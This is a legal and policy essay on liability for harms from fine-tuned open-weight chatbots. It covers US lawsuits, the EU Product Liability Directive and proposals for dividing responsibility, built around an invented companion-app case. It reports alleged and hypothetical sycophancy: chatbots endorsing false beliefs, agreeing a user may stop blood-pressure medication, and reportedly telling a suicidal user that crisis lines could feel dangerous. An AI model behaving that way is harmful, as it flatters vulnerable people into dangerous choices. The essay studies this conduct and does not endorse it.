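In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let the others proceed, including strict liability, negligence, failure to warn, deceptive practices and unjust enrichment. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would support a claim, so the ruling did not find that the app was defective or that it caused the death.

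Character Technologies argued that product liability law didn't apply because the app was a service. Conway rejected that argument only for claims about the app's design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' humanlike mannerisms. American courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products. Conway also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

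A complaint about sycophancy could concern either the app's words or its design. If the companion-app user complains about one false sentence, the company can answer that the complaint is about words. If tests show that the app endorses false beliefs far more often when users are sad, the complaint looks much more like one about design.

The part of the ruling on Google matters most for open-weight developers. Under Florida law, a component's maker is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker played a substantial part in integrating the component and the integration made the product defective. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida held that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. But the court let the claim continue because Garcia alleged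 that Google had built the original version of the underlying model, contributed intellectual property, and provided computing services without which the app could not exist.

Google denied the allegations in a mother's lawsuit over a suicide. Its spokesperson said that Google "did not create, design, or manage" the AI firm's app or any part of it, according to The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother over suicide* (2025).

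An open-weight lab's position differs from Google's, so it may not be able to rely on the point about public technology. Character Technologies could have read about Google's methods and trained its own model. The companion-app company runs weights derived directly from the lab's release, which makes the lab's contribution look more like a component. But the lab did not help integrate that component, and the user would probably have to prove that the original release was defective before anyone changed it.

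Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Conway allowed the claim because Google had allegedly researched the dangers of its own models and tailored its services to Character Technologies. Routine services open to everyone don't count as substantial help, so this theory would be hard to use against a lab or host that offers the same files to anybody.

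The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle the case before trial, so the questions about the app's design and Google's role remain undecided.

### Sycophancy as a design defect

In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated 12 suits against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT's "sycophantic design" reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI released ChatGPT without adequate testing. OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a "software-based service". If the court agreed, ChatGPT would fall outside product liability law.

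These are allegations, and as of May the basic legal questions were still open. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) expects the plaintiffs to demand internal safety evaluations, model cards and records of known risks, but few such records exist in the companion-app case.

A separate complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation*, shows how a claimant might argue that a change to a model caused harm. Kristie Carrier is suing over the death of her 24-year-old daughter Alice. The complaint alleges that in early 2024 ChatGPT responded to Alice's suicidal thoughts by urging her to contact a helpline or someone she trusted. After updates to GPT-4o, ChatGPT allegedly agreed with her refusal to call a helpline and told her that crisis lines could "feel downright dangerous."

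That before-and-after comparison isn't controlled, because Alice's circumstances and messages had also changed and the newer system could draw on memories of earlier conversations. A cleaner test would send the same messages and history to both versions. Outsiders can run this test on open-weight models, but perhaps not on ChatGPT, because OpenAI decides which versions stay available.

The parent model could also help a claimant identify a feasible safer design, which many states require in design-defect cases. The National Law Review notes that this requirement is awkward for language models, because nobody can link a particular reply to a particular line of programming. If the lab's original was safer, the companion-app user wouldn't need to find the faulty numbers inside the modified model, because the company could have used the original, which was free and the same size. The company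 might reply that a stiffer model would have made a worse companion.

### The EU's new rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. It keeps liability without fault and makes clear that software, including AI systems, is a product whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud.

The new law covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, while earlier ones stay under the old law. If the companion app launched last summer, the old law would apply. But a product that is substantially modified by a software update counts as a new product from that point. If the company switched to the merged model in January 2027, the new law could cover the app from then on.

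Member states had until December 9 to pass their own laws, and several will be late. Germany's lower house, the Bundestag, passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). In Austria, no government bill had reached parliament by December 4, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). A survey from around mid-year by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU product liability directive where things stand with member state transposition*, found no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. A directive binds governments and generally can't be enforced directly against a company, so a claimant in a late country would mostly depend on existing national law.

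Here is how the directive would probably apply to the companion-app case:

| Party | Probable position |
|---|---|
| Company | Liable as the app's manufacturer, including for a defect in the model it downloaded |
| Lab | Possibly liable as a component maker, if it released the model commercially and the original was already defective |
| Hobbyist and second person | Not covered if they shared their models outside any commercial activity |
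| Host | Usually not liable |

The two hobby uploads fall under an exemption for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Putting such software on an open repository does not by itself count as placing it on the market. If a manufacturer then builds it into a commercial product, the manufacturer, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in the software. The company therefore can't reduce what it owes the user by blaming the hobbyist.

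The lab is less certain to qualify for the exemption. As under the AI Act, free products can count as commercial, and a lab that gives away a model to attract customers for its paid services may well be acting commercially. The exemption also describes software whose source code is openly shared and doesn't mention model weights, so it may not cover a lab that publishes only the weights.

If the hobbyist had sold the warm version, they could count as a manufacturer too. This happens when someone substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially. If product-safety rules set no threshold of their own, a change is substantial when it meets both of these conditions:

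- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Unlike the AI Act's one-third threshold, this test doesn't depend on compute, so a small adapter could qualify. A measured rise in sycophancy would be good evidence that the second condition is met. Oddly, the first condition could make it harder to treat the hobbyist as a manufacturer if the lab's risk assessment had predicted that people would make the model warmer and more sycophantic.

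### Proving a defect in Europe

A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public has a right to expect or the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use and the needs of the intended users. Lonely people are an obvious audience for a companion app, and they will foreseeably mention their health. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a line in the app's terms saying it may make mistakes would not be enough.

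However, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. Showing that the lab's model was less sycophantic would help the user's case but not prove it. The user would also have to persuade the court that people could reasonably expect a companion app not to endorse stopping prescribed medication.

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm, as well as some damage to property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss. If the app had flattered the user into a bad investment, the user would need another legal basis for a claim.

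The European Parliament and Council also made it easier to prove a complicated case. Once a claimant shows that their claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely, and the court will presume it. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

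For the companion app, the most useful evidence would be the exact model file, the system prompt and the user's conversation history. With these, an expert could rerun the conversation from the evening of the fatal advice many times. The directive also lets courts require a company to compile existing evidence into new documents, but it is less clear whether they can require it to run new experiments.

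### Would the original have said the same?

If the lab or a modifier is in court, the dispute may turn on whether the original model would have given the same advice. Repeated tests can only answer this as a probability. If the derivative fails at rate p₁ and its parent at rate p₀, then the share of the derivative's failures that the changes account for is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

This assumes that the parent never fails when the derivative would have answered correctly. If it sometimes does, the share is higher.

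In 6 of 10 tries in the invented disclosure, the merged model agreed that a user could stop taking the tablets, compared with 2 of 10 for the original. The formula gives (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 67%, which suggests that the changes probably caused the bad answer. American civil courts usually require a claimant to show that something is more likely than not, which means a probability above 50%. The formula gives more than 50% only when the modified model fails more than twice as often as the original. Some American courts have used the same reasoning in cases about toxic chemicals.

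The merge failed three times as often, but ten tries are far too few to estimate that ratio precisely. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 11. With the same rates over 200 tries each, the interval would run from 2.2 to 4.0, which is entirely above two.

The choice of test matters just as much. In the same invented disclosure, the failure rate on false claims from users who felt low rose from 24% to 41%. That is a large shift, but the formula attributes only 41% of the failures after fine-tuning to the change, so on those figures the original model would have failed in most of the same cases. If an error rate rises from 20% to 28%, about the average effect that Ibrahim and colleagues found for warm models, the share attributable to fine-tuning is 29%. A fine-tuner could therefore harm many people without any one of them being able to prove that the fine-tuning was responsible.

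This calculation helps the company much less. The company answers for the whole app, so it makes little difference to the user whether the defect came from the lab, the hobbyist, the merge or the company's own system prompt.

### The developer's defenses

The lab's best defense is that somebody altered the model later. In Europe, it would have to prove that the defect probably did not exist when it released the model. It would have a strong case if the original usually corrected the user and the merge usually didn't, but the defense would fail if both models failed to correct the user at similar rates. American law has a comparable defense for substantial changes, but in many states it is weaker if the manufacturer could foresee them, and a lab that publishes a model for people to fine-tune would struggle to argue that it didn't expect fine-tuning.

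Under the European version, a manufacturer can't use the defense for a substantial modification within its control, and control includes authorizing or consenting to the modification. A permissive license authorizes everyone to modify the model, so a claimant could argue that the rule, read literally, makes the lab liable for every stranger's fine-tune. Courts will probably resist this reading, because it would leave little room for the separate rule that makes outside modifiers liable. Under the directive's recitals, merely making it possible to integrate other components also isn't consent, but the recitals don't cover licenses that expressly allow changes.

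The lab could also argue that it supplied a sound general-purpose component and the company used it badly. Under the directive, a component maker escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product. This defense would help the lab if its model behaved well on its own but became sycophantic under the company's romantic persona. Testing the original model with and without the company's system prompt would show whether that happened.

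A modifier who counts as a manufacturer has a defense if the harm came from a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This defense is easy to apply to a car with new brakes, but fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. A fine-tuner would therefore have trouble identifying an unaffected part, even if the original model gave the same bad advice.

Under the sophisticated-buyer defense, a supplier may sometimes leave it to a knowledgeable business customer to warn the public. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, California's Supreme Court held that a supplier that gives no warning of its own can use the defense only if the buyer knows or should know of the specific danger and the supplier actually and reasonably relies on the buyer to give the warning. The lab doesn't know that the companion-app company exists, so it would struggle to show that it relied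 on the company. The lab would be in a better position if it published sycophancy results with the model, because it would then have warned anyone who downloaded the model.

License disclaimers protect the lab least against claims by the injured user. The Apache 2.0 and MIT licenses provide the files "as is" and exclude liability, but the user never agreed to either. European law also prevents any contract from limiting what a manufacturer owes an injured person. A disclaimer matters more if the company pays the user and then tries to recover the money from the lab. The directive allows small software makers to agree in advance with the manufacturer that it won't seek to recover such payments from them.

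The company might argue that nobody could have discovered the problem. That defense depends on the most advanced knowledge available at the time, not on what the company itself knew. It looks weak here because researchers had already published evidence that warm fine-tuning can increase sycophancy, and testers could measure it. But national laws may treat the defense differently. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that draft laws already diverged on it.

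Blaming the user would probably work better. A court may reduce compensation if the injured person was also at fault, and stopping prescribed medication without asking a doctor could count as fault. But the company would be blaming the user for trusting a product it had built to feel like a trusted friend.

### When the fine-tuner is anonymous, abroad or broke

The user may never find out who the hobbyist is. A court might order the host to identify the account, but the host may have only an email address. Even defendants whose identities are known can be hard to bring to court. Character Technologies' founders argued that the Florida court had no jurisdiction over them, and Judge Conway gave Garcia time to gather evidence on that issue alone. A hobbyist in another country would be even harder to reach, and probably couldn't pay the damages for a stroke.

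Suing the platform that hosts the model instead isn't easy. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from many claims over content that other people provide. A host could argue more convincingly that a stranger's model is third-party content than OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT's replies are. In the EU, an online marketplace can become liable if it makes a product look like its own and fails to identify a responsible business. A platform that clearly labels a free model as a hobbyist's upload probably doesn't meet those conditions.

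European law deals with missing defendants mainly by letting the claimant pursue others. If several businesses are liable for the same harm, the user can claim the full amount from any of them. If the companion-app company is outside the EU, its importer or authorized representative there can be liable too. If the user can't identify any responsible business in the EU, they can ask a distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to do so within a month becomes liable.

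The three-year deadline for suing starts only when the user knows, or should know, about the harm, the defect and who is responsible. A final limit, usually ten years after the product went on the market, applies even if the user never learns who made it. Evidence can disappear much sooner. If the hobbyist deletes the warm version and nobody kept a copy, an expert could still compare the merge with the lab's original, but would find it much harder to tell which of the changes in between caused the harm.

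The company could also run out of money. The directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for people in that position but doesn't require them to, so the user could have a valid claim and still receive nothing.

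## How should responsibility be divided among developers, fine-tuners, hosts and deployers?

The companion-app company may have to compensate the user for all the harm from the stroke. That may be fair to the user, but it does little to prevent similar cases. The lab, the hobbyist, the second person and the host could each have caught the problem earlier, but they have little reason to check for such problems if someone else always pays.

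None of them could see the whole problem, though. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe the same difficulty for banks and other regulated firms that use AI agents. Developers know their models' limitations but not how people will use them. The firms that adapt a model are often smaller and less technically capable, but work closer to where the harm happens. Users know what they want from a system but may not know about faults found earlier. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible, but also hold others to account for what they contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

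### What each party can do and know

A developer decides whether to publish a model's weights and under which license. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standard for making that decision about advanced models. Before release, the developer can test the original model for sycophancy and candor, and publish the questions and settings so that fine-tuners can repeat the test. It can also fine-tune the model itself to see how fine-tuning by others is likely to change it.

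OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes a test of this kind, in which researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking challenges. The resulting models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" capability level in both areas, but they may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI says the results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

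That test was about dangerous capabilities, but a developer could test for traits in the same way. The lab could train its model on a few thousand affectionate conversations and see whether it became more sycophantic. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment shows that this takes little computing power. If the lab had published such a result, the hobbyist would have known what to look for. But the lab couldn't have tested the exact merge, because nobody had made it yet.

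The hobbyist knows the training data and the aim, and can test the warm version before publishing it. The second person may know nothing about the training data of either parent model, but can still test the merge.

Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of an April 2024 workshop with GitHub, lists 15 safety measures and suggests who should lead each. Developers lead or share the lead on 12, deployers on six, hosts on five, and fine-tuners on only one, which is adding safeguards for a specific use. Fine-tuners support seven others, including evaluation. That role is too small when fine-tuning changes a model's traits, because the person who trained a model to be affectionate is the best placed to know that someone should check it for sycophancy.

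A host can list the models that a model was built from, label it as untested, run a standard comparison, or remove it. It can also monitor how people use a model that runs on its own servers, but not how they use downloaded copies. Partnership on AI suggests that hosts could review a model's documentation and testing before the model goes online. It also warns that this might turn a neutral platform into a publisher, and that hosts can enforce rules more easily against registered uploaders than against people who download.

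The deployer chooses the model, the system prompt, the intended users and the monitoring. Only the companion-app company could have known that its users were lonely people who talked about their health, and only it could have stepped in once the app was running, for example by sending messages about stopping medication to a separate model that had passed a medical test. Such a system would have to scan intimate conversations, which is a real intrusion on privacy, but the app already processes every message to reply.

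### What licenses can and can't do

A developer could try to require fine-tuners to test for trait shifts through its license. The most common licenses don't do this. Apache 2.0 requires people who redistribute a changed file to keep the legal notices and say that they changed it. MIT requires them only to keep the notice. Meta's use policy for Llama comes closer by forbidding people to hide a system's known dangers from its users, but a company that never tests its model may not know of any dangers to disclose. Derivatives also often carry looser licenses than the models they are based on.

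Developers have rarely gone to court over these terms. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that no model creator had sought damages or a court order to enforce them, although some had suspended accounts. Their example is open image generators, whose licenses almost always prohibit making sexual images of people without their consent. People made such images anyway, and San Francisco's city attorney, rather than a model developer, sued website owners. In a 2026 lecture, Lambert still described many open-model licenses as untested.

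Caution is warranted for legal as well as financial reasons, because the license may not be enforceable. A traditional open-source license gives permission to use something that copyright protects, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects model weights at all. A developer could argue that the license is also a contract, but some American courts won't enforce a contract that forbids copying what copyright law leaves free to copy. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, and the companion-app company never dealt with the lab.

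License terms can still affect behavior. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) expects businesses to comply because breaking the terms is a legal risk, even if a developer might lose in court. A testing requirement would therefore probably influence the company more than the hobbyist. It could also drive both to a model with fewer conditions, a risk that Partnership on AI raises about licenses that restrict use.

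Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses to restrict. Legislatures can also require developers to include certain terms in their licenses. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to make licensees preserve a system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. If a developer learns that a licensee has removed that ability, it must revoke the license within 96 hours. A legislature could require trait disclosures in the same way. But revoking a license doesn't delete the weights, and a developer can't act against a fine-tuner it doesn't know about.

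### What gets lost along the chain

Even when everyone documents their work, information can become less accurate as it passes between parties. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) studies this in hiring tools that use the output of other companies' models. Suppose a rejected applicant asks why they got a low score. The company that made the final tool can't examine the earlier models directly, so it has to combine its own explanation with its suppliers'. Each explanation is an estimate, and the errors can build up.

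If e is the expected error in the first supplier's explanation and the chain has d models, then under the paper's assumptions

final error ≤ A^(d − 1) × e + B × (1 + A + … + A^(d − 2))

where A and B depend on the models and on how noisy each estimate is. With A = 2 and both B and e equal to 1, the limit is 3 for a chain of two models and 15 for a chain of four. In simulations with small neural networks, the combined explanations also became less accurate as chains got longer. An applicant who followed one would have had to change more about their application than if the company had been able to examine every model.

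Those experiments were about explanations of scores, so they don't show how quickly model cards lose information. Open weights also make the cause of the problem easier to avoid, because the companion-app company can test the merge itself instead of relying on the hobbyist's opinion of the warm model. But the company can't learn from testing what the hobbyist was trying to do or whether the conversations included corrections, so the fine-tuner still has to pass that on.

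Hopkins and colleagues also tested how much a developer's choices limit the people who build on its model. They trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to tell water birds from land birds. Because water birds usually appear against water, a classifier can judge by the background. The researchers trained the original models with different penalties for treating the two backgrounds unequally, then applied separate penalties during fine-tuning.

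The fine-tuned models didn't always keep the fairness of the original, so a developer can't guarantee a property by training alone. But the original still limited what fine-tuning could achieve. The stronger the fairness penalty used to train the original, the more accuracy the fine-tuned models lost when they were made fair. The developer's choice of penalty also mattered more than the fine-tuner's.

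Similarly, a fine-tuner who starts with a sycophantic model might be able to correct the sycophancy only by making the model worse at something else. The bird experiment is weak evidence for this, because it used image models and changed only their last layer during fine-tuning. LoRA can change many layers, which probably gives a fine-tuner more freedom.

### Five grounds for responsibility

People give different reasons for holding someone responsible, and in the companion-app case those reasons lead to different parties.

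| Ground | Question | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | Whose choices made the bad advice more likely? | The hobbyist if the original usually corrected users, or the lab if it didn't |
| Control | Who could still have changed the outcome? | The company |
| Foreseeability | Who could have expected this kind of harm? | The company, and a lab that follows research on warmth |
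| Benefit | Who gained from the model? | The company, and perhaps the lab and the host |
| Low-cost prevention | Who could have prevented the harm most cheaply? | The second person or the host for a general test, and the company for a test of the finished app |

Causal contribution is hard to measure for a merge, though it sounds like the most objective basis for dividing responsibility. In the invented disclosure, the lab's model endorsed 20% of false claims and the merge endorsed 32%. Suppose the hobbyist's version endorsed 38% and the role-play model 22%. The second person's merge would then be 6 points better than the hobbyist's version and 10 points worse than the role-play model. Whether that person did any harm depends on which model the company would have used instead.

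What a fine-tuner can foresee depends on expertise. A lab with a research staff should know that training for warmth can increase sycophancy, but a hobbyist may never have heard of it. A standard based only on what people actually expected would reward those who avoid finding out.

Profiting from a model is a better reason to make someone pay for harm than to blame them for it. The company earns money from lonely users, so it can buy insurance and treat compensation as a cost of doing business, while the hobbyist earned nothing. But a party can profit from a model without having been able to prevent the harm, and someone who gives a model away can still be careless.

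In an article opposing liability for AI providers whose users break securities laws, the Cato Institute explains that economists often favor holding liable the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. For a shared model, that party depends on how many companies use it. The comparison in the invented disclosure takes about two hours of computing per model. If 30 companies each tested the merge and the original, they would use 120 hours in total, while the second person or the host could run the comparison once in four. But that upstream test wouldn't include each company's system prompt, so the sensible arrangement that takes the least computing is one shared comparison plus a smaller test of each finished product.

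### Where to put the main burden

In *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, Zhang (2026) proposes putting more of the burden on fine-tuners. Zhang argues that fine-tuning changes how a model behaves, what risks it poses and which uses suit it, so liability rules are wrong to treat fine-tuning as an ordinary use of the model. Zhang calls this change "capability reconfiguration" and would base liability on who can control it. Fine-tuners would have a duty of care throughout their work, be separately liable for their data, and have to disclose risks and keep records. If their changes expanded what a model could do, courts would ask what was objectively foreseeable.

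The evidence on warmth supports Zhang's main point, since a few thousand replies were enough to change how often a model misled people. Record-keeping would also help if the hobbyist later deleted the warm version. But the hobbyist controlled only the training, not how others used the model, and did not offer it to lonely people or suggest it for medical questions. If hobbyists could owe damages for a stranger's stroke, many would stop publishing or do it anonymously, and nobody would get the records. It would be better to expect every fine-tuner to disclose and keep records, but to reserve liability for damages mostly for those who sell their models or hide what they know.

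In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing system Drupal, also starts from control but reaches a different conclusion. Buytaert holds developers responsible for testing and release, hosts for showing where a file came from and that it is intact, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. Buytaert compares this to road safety, where carmakers, drivers and bars each have their own rules.

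This division is practical because it gives each party a job it can do, but it gives fine-tuners no separate job, even though Buytaert mentions that another team might fine-tune the weights. Many of the suggested safeguards, such as human approval and the ability to undo an action, are meant for AI agents that run commands or delete files. The companion app only wrote a tender sentence, so there was no action to undo. The company also had control but lacked the knowledge it needed. Reed and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that a party should have both before others hold it accountable.

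The main argument against leaving so much to deployers is that nobody can reverse a release. Buytaert accepts this but would block a release only if it made mass-casualty or similar harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition. *Beyond the Binary* is more cautious and would tie a model's degree of openness to demonstrated safety. A sycophantic 8-billion-parameter model falls far short of Buytaert's threshold. The lab still has good reason to test such a model before release because it can't recall it afterward, though that would be a poor reason to ban it.

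Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, would regulate developers before fine-tuners, because developers are fewer and usually have more money and expertise. They recommend voluntary guidance for everyone, and rules that require developers to consider how others might modify their models. Governments would then watch for harm from modified models and regulate some fine-tuners directly if these measures weren't enough. They found few verifiable cases of harm caused by a modification, though they note that the link is hard to prove.

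Under one version of direct regulation that Williams and colleagues sketch, a fine-tuner would have duties only if rules already covered the original model. The fine-tuner would also need to have knowingly weakened the model's safeguards or have another reason to think the risk had become unacceptable. The fine-tuner would then have to register and show that the risk was acceptable. The hobbyist would probably have no duties, because the lab's model is too small for rules about the most capable models. Exempting small models makes sense for weapons and cyberattacks, the main dangers Williams and colleagues discuss, but small models can be sycophantic too.

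They also concede that many developer duties would be impractical with open models. A lab can't check the identity of everyone who fine-tunes its weights or monitor what they do. It can still assess likely changes before release, recommend tests and label versions clearly. Putting developers first therefore leaves the lab with useful work, but that work can't replace a check on the final model.

Others would hold developers liable for harm from changes they could have foreseen. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a proposed model bill for US states, would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else substantially altered the model and that alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning wouldn't count as a substantial alteration, and neither would any change that the developer should have known the release would enable. The developer would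 have to prove that the exception applies.

An open-weight developer could rarely prove that, because people obviously fine-tune friendly chatbots to be friendlier. An injured user could claim the full amount from any developer, distributor or deployer whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm, and that party could then seek contributions from the others. The bill is for "frontier" models, but part of its definition has no minimum size and includes models that can do at least two kinds of cognitive task and could cause death or severe psychological harm without meaningful human control. A claimant might argue that the lab's 8-billion-parameter model qualifies.

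The bill would protect users whose deployer has no money and give developers a strong reason to test modified versions. But it could also make developers stop publishing weights. In an industry letter, Microsoft (2026) argues that open weights let many more people examine models, find weaknesses and develop safeguards. If the lab kept its weights private, outsiders couldn't compare the merge with the original, which is the best way to find out who caused the problem. A closed-model developer can also fix its model after the first complaint, so making developers pay for every foreseeable change is harsher on those who publish weights.

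Liability also applies only after someone has been harmed. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that liability alone is inadequate for frontier AI, and that government bodies or neutral experts should check developers' work in advance. The companion app needed testing before launch, though not that level of supervision.

### Why rules for fine-tuners alone can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, used game theory to study who should have to meet a safety standard. In the simplest version of their model, a developer brings a product to safety level β₀ and a fine-tuner raises it to β₁. Their profits are

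developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

fine-tuner: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

where r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the developer's share, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of making the product safer. In the full model the two sides also bargain over δ. To keep the example simple, suppose they split the revenue equally, r is 4 and both costs are 1.

| Minimum safety level | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's profit | Fine-tuner's profit |
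|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.8 for the fine-tuner only | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 1.2 for the developer, 2.5 for the fine-tuner | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.56 | 3.31 |

If a weak safety rule applies only to the fine-tuner, the developer spends nothing on safety because it knows the fine-tuner has to reach the required level of 1.8 anyway. The product ends up less safe than it would be with no rule. When both have to meet a suitable standard, the product is safer and both earn more, because neither can leave all the safety work to the other.

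This is a theory, and it fits the companion app only loosely. It assumes that safer products earn more and that the two sides share the revenue, but the lab and the hobbyist share no revenue, and some users may prefer a companion that flatters them. Developers could still face a similar temptation to neglect candor. If only fine-tuners had to test for sycophancy, a developer could save money by releasing a more sycophantic model and leaving others to fix it.

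### If the company ignored a disclosure

In the companion-app case, how responsibility should be divided depends on what people knew and how the original model behaved. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025) proposes running the same tests on the original and modified models to decide who is liable. The modifier would be liable if only the modified model gives the harmful answer at a statistically significant rate. If the original model does too, its developer would be liable, and if both parties contributed, they may share liability.

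Suppose the second person published the invented disclosure. Before it launched the app, the company could then have read that the merge did worst with users who felt low and often agreed that a user could stop taking blood pressure tablets.

The company should pay the user in full and recover nothing from the others. The hobbyist and the second person helped cause the problem, but they gave the company what it needed to avoid the problem. The company could have used the original, trained the merge further or handled medical messages separately.

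Hacker and Holweg's test might still make the lab partly liable, because the original model sometimes gave the same bad advice. That seems too harsh, since every chat model makes some mistakes, and even a rare one becomes statistically significant with enough tries. It would be fairer to judge the lab on whether the original's error rate was unreasonably high for a general-purpose model and whether the lab was open about it. The lab should have published its baseline, but the company got that figure from the second person and ignored it.

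Disclosure shouldn't excuse everything. If the hobbyist had known about the tablet answers and still promoted the model for health advice, they would share the blame. Disclosure also wouldn't fully protect users. The host wouldn't know that the company had put the merge into a companion app, and the user wouldn't have seen the card, so nobody outside the company could stop the launch.

### If nobody disclosed the shift

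In the original version of the case, none of the model cards included sycophancy test results. The company should still pay the user, because it knew it had no results and could have gotten them cheaply. A business that sells emotional support can't reasonably assume a model isn't sycophantic just because someone else's model card doesn't mention the problem.

What the fine-tuners owe depends on why they said nothing. If the hobbyist never tested the warm version, they should have described the training data and said that nobody had checked for sycophancy. They deserve mild blame for leaving this out, since it would have taken only a few minutes to write, but they should not have to pay compensation for the stroke. If the hobbyist saw the model endorse false medical beliefs and hid it, or falsely claimed that the model was as accurate as the original, the company should be able to recover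 part of the compensation from them. The same applies to the second person.

The lab should have published a baseline. If it knew that warm fine-tuning tends to increase sycophancy, it should also have published a warning. The host should have labeled the merge untested, then run the standard comparison once the merge was popular enough. If the merge stayed obscure, the host did nothing wrong by not testing it.

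Few of these duties exist in law. Orrick points out that neither the EU's AI Act nor the Commission's guidelines make clear who must update a model's documentation after a modification too small to create a new model. This implies that the original provider remains responsible, even though it may not know about the modification. It would make more sense for the fine-tuner to document the change and the host to keep that record with the model.

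Models that are no longer available for testing are another problem. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository of original models, and a legal presumption against developers who haven't put a reference version there. A developer could rebut the presumption by showing that the original doesn't produce the harmful output. The repository would help with a closed model, whose developer can withdraw old versions. In the companion-app case, though, the lab's model is already public, and the warm version is the most likely to disappear. Hacker and Holweg's separate registry for modified models would record only their main features, so a host would also have to keep private copies of deleted parent models for testing. The host could keep only the parents of models that people still use, but would need rules for files it had to remove for legal reasons.

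### If the original was already sycophantic

Now suppose the lab's original model endorsed 40% of false claims from users who felt low and the merge endorsed 41%. The modifications would account for only about 2% of the merge's failures. Most of the causal responsibility would move to the lab, though the company would still owe the user compensation for selling an unsafe app.

How much the company could recover from the lab should depend on what the lab had told people. If the model card reported the 40% rate, the company had no reason to be surprised and should bear most of the cost. If the lab hid the result or advertised the model as unusually honest, the lab should bear most of the cost. If the lab never tested for sycophancy, they should share the cost, since the lab released a poor model to everyone and the company chose it for people especially vulnerable to its faults.

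The hobbyist would bear almost no blame on these numbers, but might deserve more, because the tests measure only what a model says, not how many people believe it. A user might ignore bad advice from a stiff chatbot but follow the same advice from one that sounds like a close friend. The warm version could then cause more harm even with the same error rate.

This version also shows that measuring only the shift from the original isn't enough. The merge would pass with a change of 1 point, even though it endorses two in five false claims. The company therefore also needs a maximum acceptable error rate, which regulators haven't agreed on. For medication, it should be far below 40%, but a limit that low might be unrealistic for harmless small talk.

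The problem would be hardest to correct here, because every derivative of the lab's model might have it. The lab could release a better version, but that wouldn't change the copies already in use. Even if the host notified every fine-tuner who had named the lab's model as a parent, each would have to decide whether to repeat their training on the new version.
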